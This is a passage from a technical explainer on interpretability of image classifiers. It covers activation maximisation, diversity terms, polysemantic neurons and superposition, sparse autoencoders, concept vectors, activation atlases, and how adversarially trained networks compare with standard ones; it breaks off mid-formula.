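The scaling is essential because a Fourier transform without it only rotates the coordinates. AAᵀ is then a multiple of the identity matrix, and plain gradient ascent follows the same path as on pixels, apart from step size. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, credit the Fourier representation itself with suppressing noise. But the algorithm they print has no scaling, so the random transformations it also includes are a more likely explanation. They also describe MACO, a 2023 method that fixes the strength of every frequency at its level in natural images and searches only over phases, which determine where the crests of each wave fall. This guarantees a natural balance of coarse and fine detail, but the balance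 then carries no information about the unit.

### The published recipe and its results

Unless they note otherwise, Olah and colleagues made every image in the article with 2,560 steps in the decorrelated space. They used Adam, a form of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each coordinate, with a learning rate of 0.05. At each step they transformed the image in this order:

1. pad it by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges
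2. shift it by up to 16 pixels
3. rescale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random
4. rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5
5. shift it again by up to 8 pixels
6. crop off the padding

The pictures become more complex with depth. According to *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, layer 3a contains textures, which appear tiled because each neuron covers only a small part of the image. Parts of objects appear in 4a, straight after a pooling step, and by 4b there is a channel for billiard balls. Layer 4c has palm trees, many wheels and dogs on leads. Layer 4d has particular kinds of animal snout, but also more channels that respond to several unrelated things. The pictures in 5a are harder to interpret, although they often still show specific subjects, such as candles or brass instruments.

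In 5b the visualisations become "mostly nonsensical collages". This is a problem for using feature visualisation to explain neighbour lists, because GoogLeNet's R(x) consists of the averages of the 5b channels. Its representation distances therefore depend on exactly the units whose pictures were least readable. The descriptions of all the layers are also the researchers' own impressions, and it takes experiments to find out whether such pictures help other people predict a unit's response.

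Researchers still use most of this method. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) combines scaled Fourier coefficients, a colour matrix and random transformations, and runs Adam for 2,048 steps. *SALVE* (2025) uses random transformations and older penalties on the size of pixel values and on total variation. It visualises the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations in terms of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

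Zhu and Cangelosi ran the search for 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which compares patches of the image with one another instead of sliding filters over it. All four networks produced red and black spots for the ladybird class. MobileNet, the smallest, repeated small motifs, while the transformer's images were vaguer and more diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute such differences to how the networks represent objects. The search settings could also be part of the cause, since Nguyen and colleagues warn that different architectures often need different settings to produce their best images.

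### The diversity term

A single picture can show only one of the things that activate a unit. Erhan and colleagues found that restarting the search from new noise often leads to a similar result, so it doesn't help much. An earlier approach, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), grouped the training images and started a search from the average of each group, but Olah and colleagues say this had limited success. They preferred to make several pictures at once, using a search that favours differences between them.

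To compare the pictures they borrowed a measure from style transfer, the technique of redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. For each picture they computed the Gram matrix of a layer, with one entry for every pair of channels i and j:

G_ij = Σ_{x,y} a_n[x, y, i] · a_n[x, y, j].

An entry is large if the two channels tend to be active at the same positions. The diversity term is minus the cosine similarity between the Gram matrices, added up over all pairs of pictures p and q:

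C = −Σ_p Σ_{q≠p} vec(G_p) · vec(G_q) / (‖vec(G_p)‖ ‖vec(G_q)‖),

where vec lists the entries of a matrix as one long vector. The search maximises C together with the unit's activation in each picture.

Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for fur and one for eyes. In the first picture, the fur channel has activation 1 at four positions and the eye channel is 0 everywhere, so the entries of the Gram matrix G are 4, 0, 0, 0. If the second picture has the same fur in four other places, its Gram matrix is identical and the cosine is 1, so moving a pattern does not lower the similarity. If the second picture also has eyes, with activation 1 at three positions without fur, its entries become 4, 0, 0, 3 and the cosine falls to 16 / (4 × 5) = 0.8.

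For channel 143 in layer mixed4a (layer 4a above), the ordinary picture shows eyes and edges that curve downwards, which suggests the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the pictures have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, but they all share the fur texture. Olah and colleagues then checked the dataset examples, which were broadly consistent with a response to fur texture. One of them was a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, which a detector of dogs' heads should not respond to.

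The term can also add things unrelated to the unit, and Olah and colleagues give eyes as an example. In the two-channel layer, adding eyes lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.8 whether or not the unit responds to them, so an element that appears in only one of the pictures is weak evidence of what the unit responds to. In the dog-fur case, the pictures without eyes were more informative, since they showed that the unit could respond strongly without them. The pictures may also differ in unnatural ways. For a channel in layer mixed5a that responds to balls, one might want separate pictures of footballs, golf balls and tennis balls, but nothing in the term favours that division.

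Cadena (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, used a similar search to study which changes to a picture barely affect a unit's response. The pictures had to activate the unit strongly and differ from one another as much as possible. Some units in early layers of VGG-19 had almost perfect phase invariance, meaning that they respond almost equally to a striped pattern wherever its light and dark bands fall. A single picture would show only one arrangement of the bands, so it wouldn't reveal that others activate the unit about as strongly.

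### Synthetic images or photographs

Dataset examples are easier to obtain than synthetic ones, because one only has to run the network on a collection of images and keep those with the highest activations. Erhan and colleagues had already recognised that someone must then decide how many images to keep and what they have in common, and that often only part of each image causes the activation. When two things usually appear together in photographs, it is also hard to tell which one a unit responds to, even by looking at more photographs.

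Olah and colleagues argue that synthesising images separates what causes a unit to respond from what only accompanies the cause. They give four examples from layer mixed4a. Channel 6 might appear to detect baseballs if judged by dataset examples, but its synthetic image shows stripes. The other three are channel 240 (animal faces or snouts), channel 453 (clouds or fluffiness) and channel 492 (buildings or sky). The search starts from noise and adds other parts of a typical scene only if they raise the activation.

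Nguyen and colleagues describe a case in which researchers searched for images that would make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches and trees but no birds, which suggested that the network didn't need a bird to produce the caption. To test this, the researchers removed the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The network's caption still mentioned a bird, which confirmed the suspicion. Top-ranked photographs alone would probably not have raised it, because most photographs with that caption contain both a bird and a branch.

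Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put the causal argument more strongly, arguing that everything in the picture is there because it made the neuron fire more. This is strictly true only if the search has no regulariser and starts from a blank image. Regularisers can add features for other reasons. A diversity term added the eyes, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) includes a penalty on pixel values to promote dark backgrounds. Regularisers can also remove patterns that activate the unit, as one did with most of the high-frequency pattern in the example with weights 3 and 4. With the usual regularisers, a prominent pattern in the picture still probably activates the unit, but the absence of a pattern is much weaker evidence that the unit doesn't respond to it.

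Synthesis is also more flexible because it does not require an existing photograph that meets the conditions. Olah and colleagues maximised two units together to see how they combine. Adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gave a black and white mosaic. Nguyen and colleagues suggest raising the score for "impala" while lowering the score for "hartebeest" to find what the network uses to tell them apart.

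Olah and colleagues concede that photographs are better at showing the range of a unit's behaviour. The search normally gives one extreme positive example, and a negative one on request. For channel 492, they could also show photographs that activated it slightly, hardly at all or negatively. They describe feature visualisation as one building block to be combined with other tools, and recommend looking at dataset examples as well.

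*Curve Detectors* separates the claim that curves cause a unit to respond from the claim that the unit responds to many kinds of curve. A synthetic picture is mainly evidence for the first claim, so *Zoom In* adds other evidence for GoogLeNet's curve units. The photographs that activate these units most contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate them moderately contain less perfect curves. When tested with artificial curves of various angles and curvatures, each unit responds only to those near its own angle, and straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. Rotating a photograph weakens one unit's response while strengthening that of the unit for the next angle. These tests can't rule out that rare images of another kind also activate a curve unit.

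## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Some units of GoogLeNet often respond to more than one kind of image. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues applied their diversity term to unit 55 of layer mixed4e and got pictures of cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

Other units in layer 4e also respond to several things, but according to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, those things usually still look alike. One unit responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros, and another to turtle shells and fretted instruments. These units may detect a single shape that has no everyday name, but it is hard to think of one that cats and cars share and most other things lack. In 5b, whose averaged channels make up R(x), the units no longer seemed to match any particularly meaningful idea. (Engstrom and colleagues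 got clearer pictures from the penultimate units of adversarially trained networks.)

An accurate picture of unit 55 can still reveal little about what layer 4e encodes. If the unit is active, the photograph may contain a cat, a fox or a car. But later layers also receive the layer's other units. Suppose another unit responds to cats and sofas, and both units have activation 1 when they respond and 0 otherwise. A unit in the next layer could add the two activations, subtract 1 and set negative results to zero. It would respond to cats but not to foxes, cars or sofas on their own, although it would also respond to a fox on a sofa. Layer 4e can therefore distinguish cats from foxes even if none of its units has a picture that shows only cats.

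### Are single units special?

The later unit in this example responds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. If a is the vector of a layer's activations, the response along a direction v is v · a. A single unit is the special case in which v has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Feature visualisation of single units is a sensible way to study a layer only if their directions are more meaningful than others.

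In their 2013 paper on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random directions in the space of activations. In AlexNet, the images with the highest activation along random directions looked as coherent as those for single units. They saw the same in a network for handwritten digits, where the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They suggested that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

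Their evidence was a visual check of a few rows of images, and people who look for something in common among ten pictures often find it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. They conclude that these patterns are weak evidence about how a network represents things.

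Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual check with a score. They used images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts. For each unit they marked the positions with the strongest 0.5 per cent of activations over the whole collection, and compared the marked region M with the region L that carried a concept's label:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

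The researchers counted a unit as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. Even a perfectly selective unit would score only about 0.1 for a concept covering 5 per cent of the images, because each unit marks so little of them. The researchers then counted how many different concepts had at least one detector in the layer.

To compare units with other directions, researchers multiplied the 256 activations at each position of AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix Q. The next layer can undo this by applying Qᵀ, so the rotated network gives the same outputs. The rotation cut the number of concept detectors by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. If concepts were spread evenly over all directions, the rotation would have changed which directions had detectors but not how many. This network was trained to classify scenes, but *Interpreting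 Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also reports a large drop for a version trained on ImageNet.

Matching units to labelled concepts, as Bau and colleagues did, gives much stronger evidence than rows of top images, but it doesn't show that units have only one meaning. When a unit matched several concepts, they kept only the best match, so a unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars could be counted as a car detector. They also couldn't match units to concepts missing from the labels.

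The two results are compatible, because the ten images that activate a direction most strongly can have something in common even if its strongest responses across a large collection don't follow the outline of any labelled object. Olah and colleagues reported that, in their experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units. They gave no rates and hand-picked the random directions they showed.

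The units' advantage probably comes from the architecture. The network sets negative values to zero separately for each unit, so rotating the activations before that step would change what the layer computes. This can lead training to align some features with units, but it does not force every feature to have its own unit.

### More features than units

The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the image, such as the presence of a cat, that has its own direction in the layer. A layer with n units can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap.

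Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the same arrangement for red, green and blue. Let the direction for cats be (0.5, 0.87), for cars (0.5, −0.87) and for boats (−1, 0). The layer's activations are the sum of the directions for whatever the image contains. One reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction and setting negative results to zero.

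| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat readout | Car readout | Boat readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Activation maximisation on unit 1 would produce an image with both a cat and a car, because together they activate it twice as strongly as either alone. That image would correctly show what activates the unit, but the layer represents cats and cars in different directions, and maximising the response along (0.5, 0.87) would produce an image of a cat without a car. The readouts are exact when an image contains one of the three things, but too low when it contains two. An image with all three gives the next layer the same input as an image with none.

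Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues calculate this for an even smaller case, in which two independent features share a single unit, one making it positive and the other negative. If each is present with probability p, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. That is 75 per cent when p is 0.2 and 99 per cent when p is 0.01. A linear decoder recovers only half, however rare the features are, so a linear probe can miss a feature that a later layer could use.

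Small networks built to test for superposition do learn it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) concludes from them that superposition definitely occurs in at least some situations. But units can be polysemantic for other reasons. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the units' axes, both units respond to both features, even though each feature could have its own unit. Random starting weights can also assign several features to one unit, and training may leave them there even when other units are free. Shi and colleagues found no measurement of how much each cause contributes in trained networks.

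Nobody has shown which explanation is right for unit 55. A shortage of units does not obviously explain the unreadable pictures from layer 5b, because GoogLeNet has 1,024 channels there and only 1,000 classes to tell apart. The layer may well represent many properties besides the classes, but the pictures alone are not evidence that it does.

### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

If the useful directions are not individual neurons, researchers need a way to find them. In 2017, Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". The most common method now is the sparse autoencoder, which learns directions from a layer's activations without labels.

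*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical one. An encoder turns the 768 activations a for a patch of an image into 8,192 feature activations z, none of them negative. A decoder then reconstructs the original activations as a weighted sum of directions d_j, one per feature:

â = Σ_j z_j d_j,

apart from a constant. Training minimises

mean squared error(â, a) + λ · mean(|z|).

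The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate. The second penalises feature activations, so the autoencoder learns to describe each patch with only a few of its 8,192 features. If the layer represents each patch as a sum of a few directions from a large set, the d_j may come to match the directions in that set.

The network and then the encoder compute a feature activation z_j from the image. Both are differentiable, so activation maximisation works as before, with z_j in place of the unit's activation. *ADAPT* (2026) applies the same objective to language models, searching for a text instead of an image.

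In *SALVE*, Vegard Flovik applied a sparse autoencoder to the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 that classified a small set of easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Each class had one dominant feature. The visualisation for golf balls started from noise, developed round shapes and ended with a dimpled texture. These pictures are far more readable than those of GoogLeNet's 5b units, but the task was also much easier. The classes shared more features on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred of them.

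One of the shared features responded to both churches and petrol pumps. Most of its top images contain something shaped like a tower, which suggests that it is not another polysemantic unit. To test whether the classifier uses the feature, Flovik reduced the weights on each unit of R(x) in proportion to the unit's share in the feature's direction. Accuracy fell on petrol pumps but changed little on churches, probably because the network has other ways of recognising them. Accuracy on chainsaws rose slightly. Flovik attributes this to a negative association the network had learned, but the edit also weakens whatever else those units represent, which could equally explain the rise.

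Dataset examples for such features need careful interpretation in vision transformers, which mix information from across the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that a feature's activation at one patch is often caused by other patches. One feature seemed to respond to open mouths, but it activated only when eyes and a nose were also in the picture.

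### Directions trained on a named concept

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can use labels instead. A concept activation vector is the direction a linear classifier learns when it separates the activations for images with the concept from those for images without it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained such classifiers for 148 kinds of object on a late layer of ResNet-50, with 50 images of each sort. The classifiers averaged 81 per cent accuracy on new images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

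To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers trained a second classifier for each object, using only images without that object. It learned to separate the images that the first classifier had wrongly accepted from the others. The second classifier for horses, for example, was trained without any pictures of horses, but when tested on horses it did almost as well as the first. Across all the objects, the second classifiers were right 74 per cent of the time. Much of the first classifiers' accuracy must therefore come from things that tend to accompany the object.

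The two directions for each object also had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the related concepts "sink" and "toilet". The similarity is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because the first direction was used to select the training images for the second, which should make the two similar.

Activation maximisation showed some of the accompanying things. The picture for the "car" direction contained stretches of road and vegetation, which became much fainter when the component that this direction shared with the second one was removed. Directions trained to respond only at the positions the object occupied gave pictures with less road around the cars, less water around the boats and less grass around the horses. Feature visualisation could therefore show that a "car" direction also responds to roads, which cannot be inferred from an accuracy score of 81 per cent.

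### Maps of a whole layer

Activation atlases show the combinations of activations that real images produce, so researchers don't have to choose which directions to visualise. Researchers run many images through the network and record each image's activations in one layer as a vector. A method called t-SNE then places these vectors on a flat map, keeping similar ones close together. The researchers divide the map into a grid, average the vectors in each cell, and generate a synthetic image whose activations match the average. Neighbouring cells should show related things.

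Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, tested whether experts can read such pictures. They built atlases for a vision transformer trained on microscope images of tissue, and four pathologists independently assigned each picture to a tissue or cancer type. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

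where P is the observed share of agreeing pairs and P_e the share expected by chance. If the pathologists agreed 80 per cent of the time and chance would give 50, κ would be 0.6.

For nine types of tissue, κ was 0.75 on real images, 0.58 on atlas images and 0.31 on images that maximised a class score. The atlas images may be easier to recognise than the class-score images because their targets come from real images. But they also came from layer 14 of 24, while the class scores come from the end of the network, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible.

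For cancers, the paper's abstract gives κ as 0.82 for coarse groups and 0.11 for individual types. The 0.82 comes from an atlas of five cancers, on which κ for individual types was 0.59. The 0.11 comes from an atlas of eleven cancers, on which κ for coarse groups was 0.37. The number and similarity of the cancers therefore mattered at least as much as how finely the pathologists had to label them.

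Agreement was also lower on real images of the cancers that were hard to tell apart in the atlases. Gustav and colleagues conclude that these cancers look alike in the atlases because the diseases are similar, not because the pictures are faulty. That is probably part of the explanation, but for the nine tissues agreement was lower on the atlas than on real images, so the pictures seem to lose some detail. Agreement also does not establish accuracy, since four people can misread a picture in the same way.

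Averaging can also create combinations that no image produced. In the two-unit example, a cell with equal numbers of cat and car images has the average (0.5, 0), the same as a single image containing a faint cat and a faint car. The atlas would show a mixture, and a viewer could not tell whether the layer fails to separate cats from cars or the grid merely put them in the same cell. Choosing a layer also requires judgement. Gustav and colleagues looked at all 24 layers before choosing one that balanced clear groups against excessive detail.

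### No unique set of directions

The directions a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its number of features, its penalty and its random starting point. Adding features often splits an existing one into narrower versions, which might reveal finer structure in the network or might only lower the training loss. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. An autoencoder with 1,000 features had a lower total of error and penalty than the best one with two, so a low training loss cannot show how many features a layer has.

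The penalty can also distort what a feature means. Suppose a layer has perpendicular directions for "animal" and "dog". A picture of a dog contains both, so an autoencoder with one feature for each would activate both, for a penalty of 2. It can halve the penalty without making the reconstruction less accurate if the "dog" feature represents both directions and the "animal" feature stays inactive whenever a dog is present. Activation maximisation on the "animal" feature would then steer away from dogs. The resulting picture would accurately show the autoencoder's feature, but the layer itself has no such feature. Shi and colleagues call this absorption and report a case in a language model, where a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short".

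Readable features also don't prove that the autoencoder has found the network's own features. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, also on language models, researchers fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. These partly trained autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of how well a short description predicts when a feature is active, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that these methods can find interpretable features even in layers without superposition, so finding them does not confirm that superposition was present.

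Some properties may not correspond to a single direction. Researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. In image networks, the angle of a curve is a plausible example. The picture of each GoogLeNet curve unit shows one angle, so recognising the units as one family requires comparing their responses, as *Zoom In* does with its rotation tests.

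## Engstrom and colleagues' comparison of standard and adversarially trained networks

Engstrom and colleagues applied both tools to a standard ResNet-50 and to one they trained adversarially. Most of their results are for Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and insects. They repeated the main experiments on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and got nearly identical results.

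### Unlike images with matching representations

They first took two unrelated photographs, x₁ and x₂, and searched for a change δ to the first that would bring its representation in the standard network as close as possible to that of the second:

x₁′ = x₁ + arg min_δ ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖.

The search easily found a close match, and x₁′ still looked almost exactly like x₁. This objective does not limit the size of δ, but the result stays near x₁ because gradient descent starts there and soon finds a match.

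A linear unit shows how such small changes can be enough to match another image's activation. Suppose the unit has 150,528 inputs, one for each colour value, and its weights all have size m but random signs. Suppose also that two unrelated photographs differ by about 0.3 at each value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The signs of these differences are unrelated to the signs of the weights, so most of the effects cancel, and the unit's activation differs between the photographs by only about 0.3 × √150,528 × m, or 116m. A search that follows the gradient avoids this cancellation because it changes each value in the direction that raises the activation. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step in a normal image file, raises the activation by 150,528 × m / 255, or 590m. About a fifth of a step per value is therefore enough to give one photograph the other's activation.

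The penultimate layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units to match at once. If they were all linear, with weight vectors at right angles to one another, the combined change would be √2,048, or about 45, times as large as for one unit. This is about 9 steps out of 255 per value, which is still hard to see. The layer would respond to only 2,048 of the 150,528 independent ways two images can differ, so x₁ could stay unchanged in all the others. Real units are not linear and their weights are not random, so this is only a rough guide.

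In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) had already used changes of about that size to alter photographs so that their representations in several networks matched those of unrelated photographs. They changed no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255. For GoogLeNet, they used the averaged layer that produces R(x) and tested 100 pairs. In 87 pairs, the altered photograph had the same three nearest neighbours as the photograph it was matched to, and in all 100 they shared at least two. A researcher who looked up the nearest neighbours of a dog photograph matched to a ship would probably find ships.

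The altered photographs are also hard to detect from their representations. Sabour and colleagues compared them with the neighbours of the imitated image in another network and found nothing unusual about where they lay. The matches do not carry over well to other networks, though. These misclassified an average of 54 per cent of the altered photographs, but usually not as the class of the imitated image.

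These results show that two images can have similar representations without looking alike. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that neighbours among ordinary photographs usually look alike, which is supported by evidence such as AlexNet's neighbour lists and the duplicates in CIFAR. The search finds δ by following the network's gradient, and *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) points out that noise of this kind is very unlikely in natural images. Nearest-neighbour search is therefore still reasonable on a collection that nobody has tampered with. The 2015 paper also suggested that the problem might disappear if representations were more regular, and adversarial training is one way to make them more regular.

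### Adversarial training as a prior

Standard training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average error over training images x with labels y:

min_θ E[L_θ(x, y)].

Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

min_θ E[max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L_θ(x + δ, y)].

For each training image, the inner search looks for the change δ that raises the error most, subject to a limit ε on its Euclidean length. Engstrom and colleagues started from a small random change, took seven gradient steps of length 0.5, and shortened δ whenever it exceeded the limit. They then adjusted the weights to lower the error on the altered image. They repeated this for every batch of images, so each attack was computed against the network's current weights.

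They set ε to 3. A change of length 3 spread evenly over 150,528 values alters each value by 0.0077, or about two steps out of 255. A change of the same length concentrated in one place could turn three black pixels white.

Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior, meaning an assumption about which features a network should use. Convolution, for example, builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Adversarial training builds in the assumption that changes to an image smaller than ε do not matter. People barely notice such changes, so the hope is that a network trained to ignore them will rely on features that people could use too.

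Suppose images of cats and dogs differ in two patterns. A faint pattern of length 1 identifies the animal every time. Spread over a quarter of the image, it changes each value by little more than one step out of 255, so nobody would see it. A bold pattern of length 20 is visible but identifies the animal only 90 per cent of the time. Standard training teaches a network to use the faint pattern, which gives 100 per cent accuracy. In adversarial training, suppose the attacker can make changes of length up to 3. The faint pattern is then useless, because a change of length 2 turns a cat's version into a dog's, but the attacker can only weaken the bold pattern from 20 to 17. The robust network therefore learns the bold pattern and has an error rate of 10 per cent.

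The real networks showed the same kind of trade-off when Engstrom and colleagues tested each ResNet-50 on unaltered images and against an attacker with the same limit of 3.

| Dataset | Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
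| ImageNet | Adversarial | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Adversarial training nearly quadrupled errors on unaltered images from the nine broad classes and lowered accuracy on the full ImageNet by 18 percentage points.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014, using handwritten digits, that training with random noise of the same size does not give a network the same resistance to adversarial examples. A network trained with random noise still misclassified at least 86 per cent of them, compared with 18 per cent for one trained on adversarial examples. They also noticed that the adversarially trained network's first-layer weights, viewed as pictures, were more localised and easier to interpret. Engstrom and colleagues found something similar near the output of a much deeper network.

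### Inverting the representation

Engstrom and colleagues repeated the search for matching representations on the robust network, running it for 10,000 steps from various photographs or from noise. Whatever the starting point, the result shared the target image's main visible features but was not an exact copy. With the standard network, the result usually looked more like the starting image than the target.

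In a second test, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from its starting photograph and measured how close it could get to the target's representation within each limit. With the standard network, the search got close after moving only a short way. With the robust network, it did not get close until the limit was far greater than the 3 used in training. Even when the limit prevented a good match, the altered photograph showed some features of the target.

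This goes beyond what training required. The objective penalises mistakes only within a distance of 3 from a training image, so a robust network could have had matching representations for unlike images just outside that distance. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that, for robust networks, images may need similar content to have similar representations. Their search cannot establish this, because it follows only one downhill path from each starting image and could miss unlike images that match equally well.

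The inversions also worked for images unlike any in the training set. Although the network had learned only nine broad classes, the search recovered recognisable versions of objects from other ImageNet classes and of structured random patterns. The robust network's R(x) must therefore contain a good deal of visual detail that its classifier does not need to tell the nine classes apart.

Inversion also makes it possible to look at points between two images. For two photographs, Engstrom and colleagues computed

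λ R(x₁) + (1 − λ) R(x₂)

for values of λ from 0 to 1 and searched for an image with each of these representations. In the robust network, one picture changed gradually into the other through plausible intermediate forms. Averaging the pixels instead gives two transparent pictures on top of each other, and the standard network's results looked much like that.

These tests all use constructed images. Engstrom and colleagues did not compare the two networks' nearest neighbours in an ordinary collection of images, so the study does not show that robust features are better for everyday similarity search.

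### Visualisation without regularisers

For the second tool, they maximised one unit of R(x) at a time:

x′ = x₀ + arg max_δ R(x₀ + δ)_i,

where i is the unit and x₀ a photograph or random noise. The search took 200 gradient steps of size 1. It used none of the penalties, random transformations or Fourier coordinates that Olah and colleagues had needed for GoogLeNet. (The settings do list a limit of 1,000 on the length of δ, but no two images with values between 0 and 1 are more than √150,528, or about 388, apart.)

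With the robust network, the search produced patterns that people can recognise. For a given unit, it produced the same kind of pattern whether it started from different photographs or from noise, and the test photographs that activated the unit most also contained that pattern. With the standard network, the result often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out, even though the unit's activation had risen greatly.

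Engstrom and colleagues also compared the robust network's pictures with regularised pictures from standard networks. They reproduced the GoogLeNet pictures of penultimate units, in which Olah and colleagues had themselves found little meaning, and made new ones for VGG16 with random shifts and rotations. They judged both sets much less recognisable than the robust network's pictures, but nobody else rated them. The standard networks also differed from the robust one in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

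Later work supports the basic observation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that people predicted units' responses better from synthetic images of a robust ResNet-50 than from those of a standard one, although real photographs helped far more. In face recognition, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that more robust networks generally had more recognisable gradients, and that the gradients of adversarially trained networks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. This can be a disadvantage, because attackers use such gradients to reconstruct the faces of people in the training data.

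Engstrom and colleagues also used the search to edit photographs. They started from an existing picture, maximised one unit, and stopped as soon as its activation exceeded that of every other unit in R(x). Stopping early preserved most of the original content. Maximising a unit they labelled "stripes" added stripes to the picture, and maximising another added red limbs. The edits worked on randomly chosen photographs, with random units as well as selected ones. These edits show only one way of raising a unit's activation, but they test its label more directly than a picture generated from noise does, because the rest of the photograph barely changes as the activation rises.

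### The claim of no additional bias

Engstrom and colleagues say that their pictures depend entirely on the model, "without introducing any additional bias". This is nearly true of the search because, with no regulariser, the main outside influences on the picture are the starting image and the number of steps.

Robust training builds in assumptions that a regulariser would otherwise add to the search. Olah and colleagues discouraged fine static while making each picture, whereas Engstrom and colleagues discouraged the network from learning to use it. They chose the changes the network had to ignore because people ignore them, and they describe robust training as inducing a human prior. The pictures therefore look meaningful to people partly because of this choice, and a different limit on the changes, or a different measure of their length, could have produced different features.

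The picture also describes the robust network. In the example with cats and dogs, it would show the bold pattern, while the standard network relies on the faint one, so someone who used it to explain the standard network would get that network's main feature wrong. A regularised picture of the standard network may be distorted, but it still describes that network.

An unreadable picture can be more accurate than a readable one. Engstrom and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial examples sometimes work by reversing features that predict the label but that people don't use. If a standard network depends on such features, an accurate picture of its units should contain patterns that mean nothing to people. Engstrom and colleagues also object that regularisers may suppress useful features of this kind. Adversarial training suppresses them too, and the 18 points of accuracy lost on ImageNet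 suggest that they helped the network classify images.

The method's value therefore depends on which network one wants to understand. Unregularised pictures are better evidence than regularised ones for someone who plans to use the robust network. But someone who has to explain an existing standard classifier would, by training a robust replacement, end up explaining a different network.

### Do robust networks share human invariances?

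An invariance is a change in the input that leaves a response the same. Matching images reveal a network's invariances because the images differ but R(x) is almost the same for both. If people see the same thing in both images, they share that invariance with the network. Engstrom and colleagues judged by eye whether the images looked alike, so other researchers tested this with experiments.

In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) inverted the representations of 100 images in each of several networks, starting from noise. Crowd workers then said whether each result looked more like the target image or the noise. They chose the target 99.5 per cent of the time for a robust ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the same limit of 3, compared with 5.3 per cent for a standard one. This test is lenient, because almost any visible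 object looks more like a photograph than like noise. In a harder test, workers matched each result to one of three similar photographs. They were right 97 per cent of the time for the robust network, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing, so its inversions must preserve details that distinguish similar pictures.

Robust training alone does not ensure this. On CIFAR-10, workers chose the target 96 per cent of the time for a robust ResNet-18 but only 39 per cent for a robust VGG16, although the two networks were about equally resistant to attack.

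Nanda and colleagues then looked for matches that Engstrom and colleagues' search might have missed. They minimised

‖R(x_t) − R(x)‖ / ‖R(x_t)‖ − λ · LPIPS(x, x_t),

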